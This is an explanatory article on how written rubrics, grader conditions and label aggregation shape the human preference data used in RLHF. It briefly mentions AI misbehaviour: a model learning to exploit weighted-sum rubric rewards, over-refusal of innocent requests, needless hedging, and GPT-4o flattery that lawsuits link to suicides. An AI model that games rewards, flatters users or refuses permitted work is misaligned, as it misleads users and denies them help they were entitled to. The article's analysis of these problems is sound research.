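# How Written Grading Rubrics Shape the Human Preference Data Used to Train Language Models

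## What preference data is and where a written rubric enters it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its first training, on a huge body of existing text, gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't teach it to answer questions consistently well. Companies train it to do that in later stages. In one of these, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read the model's answers and judge them. Their recorded judgments are the preference data.

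Most of these people are paid contractors, here called graders. Before they start, the company gives them a rubric, a set of written criteria and rules for judging an answer. The training data usually doesn't include the rubric, so the rubric can shape the model only through the judgments graders make using it.

Language models now do much of this grading too. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised as late as November 2026, reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. They publish very little of it. Lambert knows of no open model whose makers released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outsiders' knowledge of the practice comes from a fairly small number of papers and datasets.

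### From two answers to a preference label

Suppose a user asks a model for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and the model answers twice. Answer A is a list of five short, concrete suggestions. Answer B makes similar suggestions inside three paragraphs of encouragement. A grader reads both, applies the rubric and picks A. The preference label records that A is better than B for this prompt.

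The label is purely relative and doesn't include the reason for the choice. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer need not be correct, since the grader may have picked the less bad of two answers that both contain errors.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the best-known public account of the process, describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, and the reward-model data covered about 33,000 prompts. To save time, each contractor ranked four to nine answers at once, which yielded between six and 36 pairs per ranking. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons, so a typical label was one person's judgment, made under instructions.

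### How a reward model learns from the labels

During training, the language model produces far more answers than people could grade, so a reward model grades them instead. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number, the score r, for any prompt and answer.

To get from labels to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of the 1950s. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge picking A equals A's share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is written as e raised to the power of a score, that share becomes:

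P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Say the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that graders will pick A about 73 times in 100. If the difference were 3, the prediction would be about 95 times in 100, and if the scores were equal, it would be 50. The formula uses only the difference, so adding 10 to both scores would not change the prediction, and a score of 2 has no meaning by itself.

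Training starts with poor scores and corrects them label by label. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the grader's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the grader picked A and 1.31 if the grader picked B. Reducing the average penalty over the dataset raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the result as a proxy that is poorly determined where there are few comparisons.

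The formula does not include the grader's reason for preferring A. If a rubric leads graders to favor short answers, brevity raises an answer's score the same way accuracy does.

Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labels. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), these methods still leave open whose preferences count.

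### Ratings and comparisons

A grader can either rate answers or compare them. A rating is a score for one answer on a fixed scale, often 1 to 5. In a comparison, the grader picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, sometimes noting whether it is "slightly" or "much" better. Developers can turn ratings into preference labels by pairing a higher-rated answer with a lower-rated one, or they can train a reward model to predict the rating. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supporting information.

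The two formats do not always give the same label. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same set of answers. Graders rated each answer from 1 to 5 and then had to say which of two answers was better, with no option for a tie. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, graders still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, because a five-point scale is too coarse to record those differences.

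Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found a much larger gap. Over 500 pairs, the verdict implied by people's ratings differed from their direct comparison 58% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the conflict because it counts a tie in one format and a preference in the other as a disagreement, and graders often gave the top score of 7, which makes ties likely. People also disagreed within a single format. In comparisons, a fourth grader's agreement with the verdict of three others was only about 63%, even with half credit when one side called a tie. But some of the difference between formats seems to come from the content of the answers. In examples that Bansal and colleagues examined, graders rated the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one when comparing the two directly.

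Another weakness of ratings is that people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments rather than model answers, one grader's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across graders. In a comparison, the same person judges both answers, so these differences largely cancel out. However, a comparison cannot record that both answers are poor or that both are excellent.

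Neither format is clearly better for training. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on matched data of each type and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with known better answers. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0, and the best trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7. Training the ratings model further on comparisons raised its score to 93.7.

### Three kinds of rubric

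The word "rubric" comes from education, where it means a scheme for marking students' work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality: a single overall verdict, a separate score for each quality, or a list of yes-or-no items. The rubrics given to graders of model answers fall into roughly the same three types.

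General guidelines apply to every prompt. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told graders to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and to work out what the user had wanted. The grader weighs all this and gives one overall judgment. Chen and colleagues regard this kind of grading as a forerunner of true rubrics, though the guidelines can be long. Lambert describes detailed instructions covering many corner cases and priorities, which the company and its data vendor agree on before work begins.

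Other rubrics set a separate scale for each of several qualities, called axes. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data has five: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Separate scores show where an answer is weak, but somebody has to decide how much a point of correctness should count relative to a point of coherence.

A prompt-specific checklist covers a single prompt. Lambert reprints one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Its items include whether the answer names exactly five artifacts and whether each comes from a different culture and period. Some items are tagged "hard rule", while others, such as clear organization, count as "principles". Models write and apply many of these checklists today, but experts write them too: *Rubricon* (2026) draws on HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which physicians wrote the criteria and weighted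 them by importance. A checklist leaves little to the grader's judgment, but an answer gets no credit for a strength the checklist's writer did not foresee.

One project may collect several kinds of judgment. OpenAI's graders ranked answers, rated their quality from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer contained made-up facts.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Companies and researchers often check grading by measuring agreement, which is how often two graders working separately reach the same verdict. InstructGPT's graders agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but two people choosing by coin flip would agree half the time.

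Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If OpenAI's graders picked the first and second answer about equally often, 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. Weighted kappa, used for judgments on a scale, penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 for their raw comparisons and 0.878 after dropping outlying grades and contested items.

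An experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* shows why the correction matters and what a rubric can do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
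| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

(The kappa here is Fleiss' version, for more than two graders.) The first group's raw agreement is close to that of OpenAI's graders, but its kappa is far lower. This implies that one verdict was much more common than the other, so chance alone would have produced agreement about two-thirds of the time. The detailed guidelines greatly improved agreement, whereas the short definition did not improve it.

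The jump in kappa to 0.78 shows that people with detailed guidelines applied the same rule. Kappa does not measure whether that rule picks out the posts that people find hateful. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether such labels capture preferences at all, gives the example of a grader who always reads "helpful" as "informative". This grader will look highly reliable on repeated tests while measuring something other than what the company intended. A rubric can cause the same error across a whole workforce. If it defines helpfulness as the number of relevant facts, graders may agree almost perfectly, and the labels will favor answers with more facts even when the user wanted reassurance.

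Agreement can be low even when the grading is good. One person may want a detailed answer that another finds too long. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this case as a reason to doubt that every task has a single correct preference.

### What a label might record

The label might be meant to record the company's standard, which is the choice the rubric's writers would have made. It might instead be meant to record the grader's own taste, or what readers would judge good. Readers here are people who read an answer for their own purposes and without a rubric.

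In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) makes a closely related distinction between three roles a grader's judgment can play. Graders may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge, in which case the designers can overrule them. Graders may instead provide evidence, either about a fact or about what the wider community thinks, and designers who ignore it lose information. Or graders may have the authority to decide, which Coyne thinks is plausible only for a group that represents the population. Checking whether graders agree makes sense when the target is the designers' standard or a fact, but not when the labels should reflect the range of public opinion.

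Real projects mix these targets. Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, since they wrote the instructions and answered graders' questions about hard cases. They also asked graders to infer what the user intended, and conceded that a grader who has read only the prompt may guess wrong. Coyne objects that a grader told to check for helpful, truthful and harmless answers cannot tell whose sense of those words to apply. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic instead mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional graders follow their instructions or their own values.

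The choice of target often makes no difference because one answer is plainly better by any standard, but it matters in cases like one from InstructGPT. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues note that the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect, but did not test, that the model hedged partly because their instructions told graders to reward humility about what one knows. If so, graders who correctly followed the company's standard helped train the model to give a worse answer to a simple question.

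### Why companies write the standard down

Many companies prefer written rules, even though they could avoid this risk by only asking people which answer they like. Röttger and colleagues explain why with the example of a social media company that enforces its own content policy. The company needs labels that follow the policy, whatever the moderators privately think. Similarly, a model developer that wants certain requests refused can use written rules to get refusals that graders' tastes might never produce.

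Rules also make the labels more consistent, which matters more when a single contractor judges each pair. With a written standard, the company can trace a disagreement between graders to a misapplied or unclear rule and correct the problem. No document anticipates every answer, so graders still use their own judgment in cases the rules don't cover.

The other advantage of a written standard is that people can audit it. If the company shares it, they can read it, dispute it and compare it with how the model behaves. Tracing a particular label back to a particular rule is harder, because *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) reports that graders usually don't record which guideline they relied on.

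## What a rubric says and how a contractor applies it

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes an appendix with the guidelines NVIDIA gave its graders for HelpSteer3, the successor to its HelpSteer2 data, which contains just over 40,000 pairs of answers. The guidelines run to several thousand words, much of them about awkward cases, and are detailed enough for a reader to follow a single grading task from start to finish.

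### One task under the HelpSteer3 guidelines

The grader sees a conversation between a user and a chatbot that ends with a request, followed by two answers from different models. The requests come from collections of real chatbot conversations. The grader judges only the two answers but also has to read the earlier turns, because an answer can contradict or repeat them.

First, the grader decides whether to grade the task at all. There are 11 flags, though not all of them apply to every grader, and ticking any one ends the task. Some flags cover practical problems, such as a request for more than 2,000 words or for a summary of a web page the models could not open. Others exclude whole subjects, including medical, legal, financial and insurance advice and anything unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. The grader should flag a novelist's question about what a fictional hero would put in a makeshift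 bomb, and also a question about what to do about feeling depressed. The dataset is therefore meant to contain no judgments about how to answer questions like these, and a reward model trained only on it would have to score the answers using what it learned from other subjects.

In one example from the guidelines, the prompt asks who won Euro 2024, the European soccer championship. One answer is that Spain won on July 13 in Munich, and the other is that England won on July 14 in Berlin. Spain actually won on July 14 in Berlin, so the first answer has two errors and the second has one. The flag for recent events covers only those after the end of July 2024, so it doesn't apply to this task, but it would apply to a question about medals at that summer's Olympics.

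The grader next rates each answer from 1 to 5 on five axes and ticks boxes for specific faults. Wang and colleagues do not give scores for their example, but a grader could reasonably fill in the form like this:

| Field | Spain, July 13, Munich | England, July 14, Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and completeness | 3 | 2 |
| Coherence and clarity | 5 | 5 |
| Simple (1) to complex (5) language | 2 | 2 |
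| Succinct (1) to verbose (5) | 3 | 3 |
| Helpfulness, overall | 3 | 1 |
| Boxes ticked | Contains incorrect information | Contains incorrect information |

The scores for complexity and verbosity describe the answer rather than rate its quality. A 5 for verbosity means the answer is long for what the user asked, whether the extra length is repetition or useful detail. For helpfulness, the grader makes an overall judgment based on the other four axes and anything else they consider relevant, without using a formula.

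Each answer has 12 checkboxes, five for correctness and seven for coherence, covering faults such as missing information, an unwarranted refusal, repetition and contradiction. Here both answers get the same tick, because the box for incorrect information does not distinguish a wrong city from a wrong winner. Counting errors would be worse, because it would favor the England answer. NVIDIA instead tells graders to weigh the overall effect of the errors, which favors the Spain answer.

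A few rules are much more exact. If a user writes in Chinese, the grader takes two points off coherence for an answer in English and four for an answer in Japanese. The penalty for English is smaller because the guidelines assume the user is fluent in it, though a Chinese reader who knows no English might find both answers equally useless.

The grader then writes 50 to 250 words justifying each helpfulness rating. The first sentence follows a template ("The response is mostly helpful"), and the grader may not use lists, write in the first person or mention the other answer. These rules make the explanations uniform, but they also make a grader who is unsure write in the same declarative form as one who is certain.

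The comparison comes last and has seven options. The grader can rate either answer slightly better, better or much better, or mark neither as valid. There is no option for a tie, so a grader who sees no difference should rate the shorter answer slightly better. The guidelines also set a priority order, with helpfulness first and length and complexity near the bottom as tie-breakers. The grader then explains the choice in a second explanation of 10 to 50 words.

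How strong the preference should be depends mainly on the gap in helpfulness, and the permitted ranges overlap:

- "Slightly better" fits a gap of zero or one point.
- "Better" fits a gap of one or two.
- "Much better" fits a gap of two or more.

The gap of two in the table allows either "better" or "much better". Another grader might give the Spain answer a 2 for helpfulness, which reduces the gap to one and allows "slightly better" or "better". Because both answers would then score 2 or less, that grader could also choose "neither is valid", although NVIDIA reserves it for egregious failures. A single vote for "neither is valid" removes the pair from the dataset. Graders who all follow the rules and prefer the Spain answer can therefore submit four different verdicts.

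The written explanations give some idea of what graders were thinking about. Wang and colleagues searched them for keywords and found words about correctness in 49%, coherence in 50% and length in 31%. For coding tasks, 38% mentioned length. They attribute the higher share to an extra instruction for coding tasks, to check whether the code has enough comments. That is plausible, but answers to coding prompts were also about a fifth longer than answers to general ones, which could have drawn graders' attention to length without any instruction.

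### Who graded HelpSteer3

More than 6,400 people from 77 countries or regions did the grading. Scale AI hired and managed the graders for general, scientific and coding tasks, and a second vendor, Translated, did the same for tasks in languages other than English. Scientific tasks required a relevant degree, coding tasks required experience in software engineering, and multilingual tasks required fluency. In the general group, 57% of graders were in the United States, while the coding group was 25% American, 20% Indian and 15% Egyptian.

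Three to five people judged each pair independently. For the pairs that NVIDIA released, that makes roughly 120,000 to 200,000 judgments, or about 20 to 30 per person. The work was probably uneven, with a core group grading a great deal and many people grading too little to get much practice applying such a long document.

Graders could use a search engine to check facts but could not use AI tools, and both vendors took steps to prevent their use. If a grader pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the developer pays for human judgment but trains on a model's preference, and cannot detect this from the label.

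### What OpenAI told its graders in 2022

The InstructGPT instructions left more to the grader's judgment. Ouyang and colleagues reprint an excerpt that defines the three criteria mostly through examples. A helpful answer is clear, addresses the question the user meant to ask and does not ramble. A truthful answer corrects false premises, so if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should say that she didn't, not that the reason is unclear. A harmless answer avoids abusive language and bad real-world advice.

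These criteria can conflict, and OpenAI prioritized them differently at different stages. It told graders labeling training data to treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion. For the final evaluation of the models, it told them that being truthful and harmless mattered more for most tasks.

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of a scientist. One answer is full and well written but includes an award the scientist never won. The other is accurate but thin. A grader labeling training data would have had good reason to pick the first. In the final evaluation, the grader would normally have picked the second, but could choose the first if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. The grader had to decide whether one invented award was a slight lapse.

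OpenAI therefore trained its model mainly on one standard and tested it on another, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged. They were looking for ways to put truthfulness and harmlessness first during training too, particularly by having the model refuse some requests, but they worried that it would also learn to refuse innocent ones.

For borderline cases, graders were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant helping them with the task. This question is easy to apply, but it reintroduces the grader's own taste into a process the written criteria were meant to standardize.

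Researchers also changed the instructions during the project, rewriting confusing or inconsistent passages and revising others as they worked out what they wanted to measure. This probably improved the later labels, but it also means two labels in the same dataset can reflect different rules. A reward model trained on both would learn from them as if they followed the same rules.

OpenAI chose its graders partly for agreeing with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. Some of the later agreement among graders may therefore come from this selection rather than from the written rules. In a voluntary survey, all 19 graders who replied agreed that the instructions were clear, and 17 agreed that the pay was fair. However, those 19 were about half of a small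 workforce in direct contact with the researchers.

Two years later, OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), a much fuller statement of how it wanted its models to behave. OpenAI intended the draft partly as guidelines for graders but had not yet used it in that form, although it had based parts of it on documents already used in RLHF. The draft is therefore good evidence of the standard OpenAI was aiming for, but not of the exact rules graders were given.

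### Project Lily

More recent evidence comes from leaks. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in September, describes internal guides, Slack channels and the rating system used by hundreds of OpenAI contractors. Contractors working on real ChatGPT conversations read the user's prompt, summarize what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique a set of answers.

The summary partly guards against misreading the user. Writing down the user's intention first makes the contractor settle on one reading before seeing how well the answers fit it. A reviewer could also check the summary. But if the reading is wrong, every rating in the set will probably be wrong in the same way.

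Contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's "memories", which describes what that person has used ChatGPT for and can include where they live. HelpSteer3's graders saw only the conversation. The extra context could help a grader judge whether an answer suits that particular user, but it also reduces the user's privacy. OpenAI removes usernames and filters the conversations for personal information, though it acknowledges that the filter misses some.

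According to one guide, an excellent answer understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter and agree with users, and not to describe itself as if it were human. OpenAI has strong reasons to write rules about flattery, since several lawsuits allege that flattery by an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides. But a contractor who has to reward warmth and penalize flattery must decide where one becomes the other, and two careful people could decide differently.

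HelpSteer3 excluded risky subjects, but a company that sells a chatbot to the public needs rules for them. Futurism, a technology news site, describes leaked safety guidelines from Surge AI, a vendor whose contractors help train models such as Anthropic's Claude. The guidelines, last updated in July 2024, cover medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexually explicit content. Surge has said the document is several years old and was purely for internal research, so it is weak evidence of the instructions any customer's graders received.

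Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. That does not establish what its reviewers look for.

### Graders who use AI, and graders who stop trying

A rubric affects the labels only if graders apply it, and OpenAI's vendors employ a second layer of contractors to check that they do. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a document written for these reviewers. They may not use AI in their own work, including Grammarly and machine translation. They also may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. If they suspect a grader of using AI, they should judge "the overall pattern, not one clue" and not tell the grader what gave it away.

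The document shows that the company expects graders to cheat in this way, but the only evidence of how many do is the testimony of a few anonymous contractors. Two of them said that people had lost their jobs over it. One said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, a vendor that employed two of the contractors, says that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

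The signs that a grader used a chatbot include repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Most of these are features of writing, so they mainly help reviewers catch critiques written by a chatbot. A grader who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then explains the choice in their own words would be hard to detect. An honest grader who naturally writes in a formulaic style may also come under suspicion, and the secrecy about the signs would make it hard to respond.

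Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they either paid no attention and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

The doubt is partly justified. Suppose careful graders pick the answer favored by the rubric 80 times in 100. If one label in 20 is random, the figure falls to 78.5. If those labels instead reverse a careful grader's choice, it falls to 77. The reward model would still score the favored answer higher, but under the Bradley-Terry formula the gap in score between the two answers would shrink from 1.39 to 1.30 in the first case and 1.21 in the second.

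Averages are less reassuring for an individual pair. HelpSteer3 collected several judgments of each pair and discarded outliers, which would often remove a lone saboteur's judgment. OpenAI's 2022 project usually had one contractor judge each comparison, so a bad label would have gone straight into the training data. One confession is also not enough to establish how common such behavior is.

### Training, pay and time

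Most graders presumably try to do the job properly, but how well they can do it depends on their working conditions. Companies and workers describe those conditions very differently.

According to Wang and colleagues, NVIDIA's vendor Scale AI says it sets pay by project, skill and local living costs and has a support team that handles pay disputes. Translated, another vendor, says it pays active graders at least their local minimum wage and limits new sign-ups so that people spend less unpaid time looking for tasks. For the first HelpSteer dataset, graders had to complete a training course and pass trial assignments before they could join.

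*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Some 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

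These are workers' own reports, collected by a union with an interest in the subject, and they cover many kinds of data work besides grading answers. They do not contradict what NVIDIA's vendors say about their own workers, but they suggest that NVIDIA's account may not be typical.

Neither source measures how such conditions affect grades, but some effects can be inferred. A grader without training in chemistry cannot tell whether an answer about a reaction is right. The form still requires a score for correctness, so the grader has to rely on visible qualities such as clarity, confidence and detail. Unpaid waiting makes this more likely, because a person who has waited an hour for a task has a reason to accept one they should decline.

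Time pressure probably matters most. A Guardian report on contractors who rate Google's AI products, reposted as *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, describes a rater who had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within 10 minutes. She said the pressure had given her panic attacks. Thousands of people do this work for Google through the contractor GlobalLogic, and the Guardian interviewed 10 current and former employees, so it is unclear how common her experience is.

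There is no sign that HelpSteer3's graders faced such a limit, but their form gives an idea of what 10 minutes would allow. The average conversation and its two answers come to about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which takes four or five minutes to read. In the remaining time, the grader would have to give 10 ratings, consider 24 boxes, choose between the answers and write at least 110 words of explanation. Searching the web to check a claim is optional, so a rushed grader could skip it and still submit a complete form, including a correctness score for claims they hadn't checked.

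## How grades are turned into training labels

A completed grading form contains many scores for two answers, but a preference label records only one overall verdict. A developer can rank the criteria and pick the answer that scores better on the highest-ranked criterion where the two differ. The developer can also add up weighted scores, or ask the grader which answer is better once the scoring is done. If several people grade the same pair, the developer must also combine their verdicts, which may conflict. These choices can reverse a label even when the graders' opinions of the answers stay the same.

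### A priority order

In the guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues told graders to judge answers by four qualities, in this order:

1. Instruction following: the answer does everything the prompt asks, with the core request counting most.
2. Correctness: the answer is accurate and complete. Graders should search the web if they are unsure.
3. Formatting: the layout suits the content, such as an itinerary split by day.
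4. Clarity: the answer is easy to understand and has no irrelevant padding.

When two qualities conflict, the grader should favor the higher one. A table that the user asked for counts as an instruction, so leaving it out is a much more serious fault than failing to think of one. Ranking layout above ease of understanding is debatable, and it matters in a case like this one, with each quality scored from 1 to 5:

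| | Instruction following | Correctness | Formatting | Clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Answer B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 |

B wins under a strict priority order because the answers tie on the first two qualities and B scores higher on the third, formatting. Clarity ranks below formatting, so it doesn't affect the result. A has the higher plain average because its two-point lead in clarity outweighs its one-point deficit in formatting.

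This simplifies the real guideline. NVIDIA's graders did not score these four qualities separately, and an instruction to "favor" higher priorities leaves some room for common sense when one answer is laid out slightly better and the other is far easier to follow. A strict order leaves no such room, because a lower-priority quality counts only when two answers tie on every higher one. On a 100-point scale, two answers would rarely tie on instruction following, so the other three qualities would hardly ever matter.

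One practical advantage of a strict order is that many disagreements between graders don't affect the result. A disagreement changes the winner only if it affects the criterion that decides the pair. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a set of legal answer pairs labeled by applying a hierarchy of criteria to a language model's grades. When three other models regraded all 2,400 answers, the four models agreed rather poorly on faithfulness (a kappa of 0.379), but 91.7% of the pairs kept the same winner and only 1.2% reversed. Because the graders were models, this result is evidence about the rule, not about how people would grade.

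### How much better

HelpSteer2-Preference's graders also had to state the strength of their preference, and Wang and colleagues gave them rules for that too:

- "Slightly better" is for minor differences or matters of taste, with no difference in instruction following or correctness. Ties go to the shorter answer, as in HelpSteer3.
- "Better" is for a clear difference where the worse answer is still appropriate. It also covers two correct answers of which one is clearer or better formatted.
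- "Much better" applies when only one answer is correct or only one follows the instructions. It also applies when there are major differences in readability and formatting.

A pair that differs only in layout could therefore get any of the three strengths, depending on whether the grader judges the difference to be minor, clear or major. A badly laid-out answer can also lose by as much as a wrong one, even though correctness ranks above formatting in the priority order.

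NVIDIA used the strength of each preference in training. Its best method multiplies the penalty for each label by 1, 2 or 3 according to that strength. If the reward model scores the rejected answer one point above the chosen one, the penalty is 1.31 for a "slightly better" label and 3.94 for a "much better" one. Reward models trained from scratch this way scored 92.7 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for those trained without preference strength.

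Strength may help partly because strong preferences are more reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers used only "much better" ones to test models. The sample is small, but the finding fits NVIDIA's assumption that errors are more common among slight preferences.

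### A weighted sum

The usual alternative to a priority order is to multiply each score by a weight and add up the results:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

In the example above, A leads B by two points on clarity and trails by one on formatting, so A wins if formatting has less than twice the weight of clarity. If the weights differ enough, they reproduce the strict priority order. With weights of 125, 25, 5 and 1, no lead on the lower qualities can make up for a one-point deficit on a higher one, and B wins by 748 to 745.

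Weighting all criteria equally is the simplest choice, but it can rank the worse answer higher. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the capital of France where a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing satisfies more criteria than the correct answer, Paris, and so scores higher. In another of the paper's examples, a less informative answer wins because three overlapping criteria all reward it for the same recommendation. A long checklist can therefore give a quality extra weight by accident, because its writer described that quality in several ways.

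When the reward is a weighted sum, a model can learn during training to exploit it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer which misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. One remedy is to check the essential criteria before applying the weighted sum. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer gets zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise it gets its weighted total, so the additional criteria count only for answers that pass this check.

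Designers can assign the weights or learn them from preference data. But *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that, with model graders, criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence if scores vary more on one than on another. The same would apply to scores from people. Answers in HelpSteer2 averaged 3.64 for coherence on a scale from 0 to 4, which leaves little room for coherence scores to separate them, whatever the weight.

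Evidence on how much the weights matter is mixed. Yang and colleagues had a language model compare criteria two at a time and derived weights from its choices. These weights worked better than equal ones on six sets of answer pairs. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports no consistent gain from changing the weights or adding a hierarchy when the criteria and the judgments on them stayed the same. But the baseline in that experiment already weighted each criterion by importance. Both results could be right if rough weights provide most of the benefit.

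Wang and colleagues made a related comparison using the human ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. They trained one reward model on all five rating axes, combining its predictions in a weighted sum, and another on the helpfulness rating alone. The helpfulness model scored 93.0 on RewardBench and the five-axis model 92.4. The five-axis model had an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose its weights by searching for the combination that scored highest on RewardBench itself. The gap is small, and the five-axis model did better on the hardest chat questions, 85.5 to 84.2. But the extra axes brought no overall gain here, perhaps because graders had already taken them into account when rating helpfulness.

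### A separate comparison after the ratings

NVIDIA took the labels for HelpSteer2-Preference from a direct comparison that graders made after rating both answers. No formula connects the ratings to this comparison, so in the example, a grader could choose either A or B.

The comparisons followed the ratings closely. The correlation between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the final preference was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. However, the same people gave both judgments in the same task, and someone who has just rated one answer a 4 and the other a 2 will probably feel bound to prefer the first. The correlation was also calculated from averages, after Wang and colleagues had removed outlying grades, so it would probably be lower for individual graders.

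The ratings and comparisons still differed often enough to matter. In 7.4% of pairs, the ratings differed but the comparisons showed no preference. Labels based on ratings alone would also have missed graders' consistent preference for one answer in 45.5% of equally rated pairs. Training on the comparisons improved the reward model that scored 93.0, while further training on pairs derived from the ratings left it at 92.9.

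### The consensus filter

Three to five people compared each pair of answers in HelpSteer2-Preference, scoring it from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. To get one label, Wang and colleagues averaged the three scores closest to one another and rounded to the nearest whole number. They dropped the pair if those three scores spanned more than two points.

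In the paper's example, a pair has the verdicts [−3, −1, 2, 3]. The filter drops it because the three closest verdicts, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. If the verdicts were [−3, 2, 2, 3], the filter would discard the −3 and keep the pair with a label of 2.

Next they dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as [−1, −1, 1]. This left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the original number. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose at each step:

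| Step | Pairs dropped | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts | None | 0.489 |
| Keep the closest three, drop wide spreads | 10% | 0.843 |
| Drop averages that round to zero | 22% of the rest | 0.878 |

The last two figures measure agreement after the researchers had filtered out disagreement. Three verdicts that span no more than two points can favor different answers only if each is −1 or 1, and their average then rounds to zero. So in every pair that remains after both steps, the retained graders all prefer the same answer and can disagree only about how much better it is.

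Even random grading would look consistent after this filtering. If three people picked among the six options at random, only about a quarter of the pairs would remain, but they would have a weighted kappa of about 0.86 (or 0.77 if the formula treats −1 and 1 as neighboring categories). The 0.489 shows that NVIDIA's graders were not picking at random, and it is also the figure to use for how well they agreed. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues used the same filter and report a post-filtering kappa of 0.890.

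The filter can also hide real disagreement. Suppose five graders give scores of −3, −3, 2, 2 and 3. The closest three are 2, 2 and 3, so the pair enters the training data with a label of 2, although two of the five graders thought the other answer was much better.

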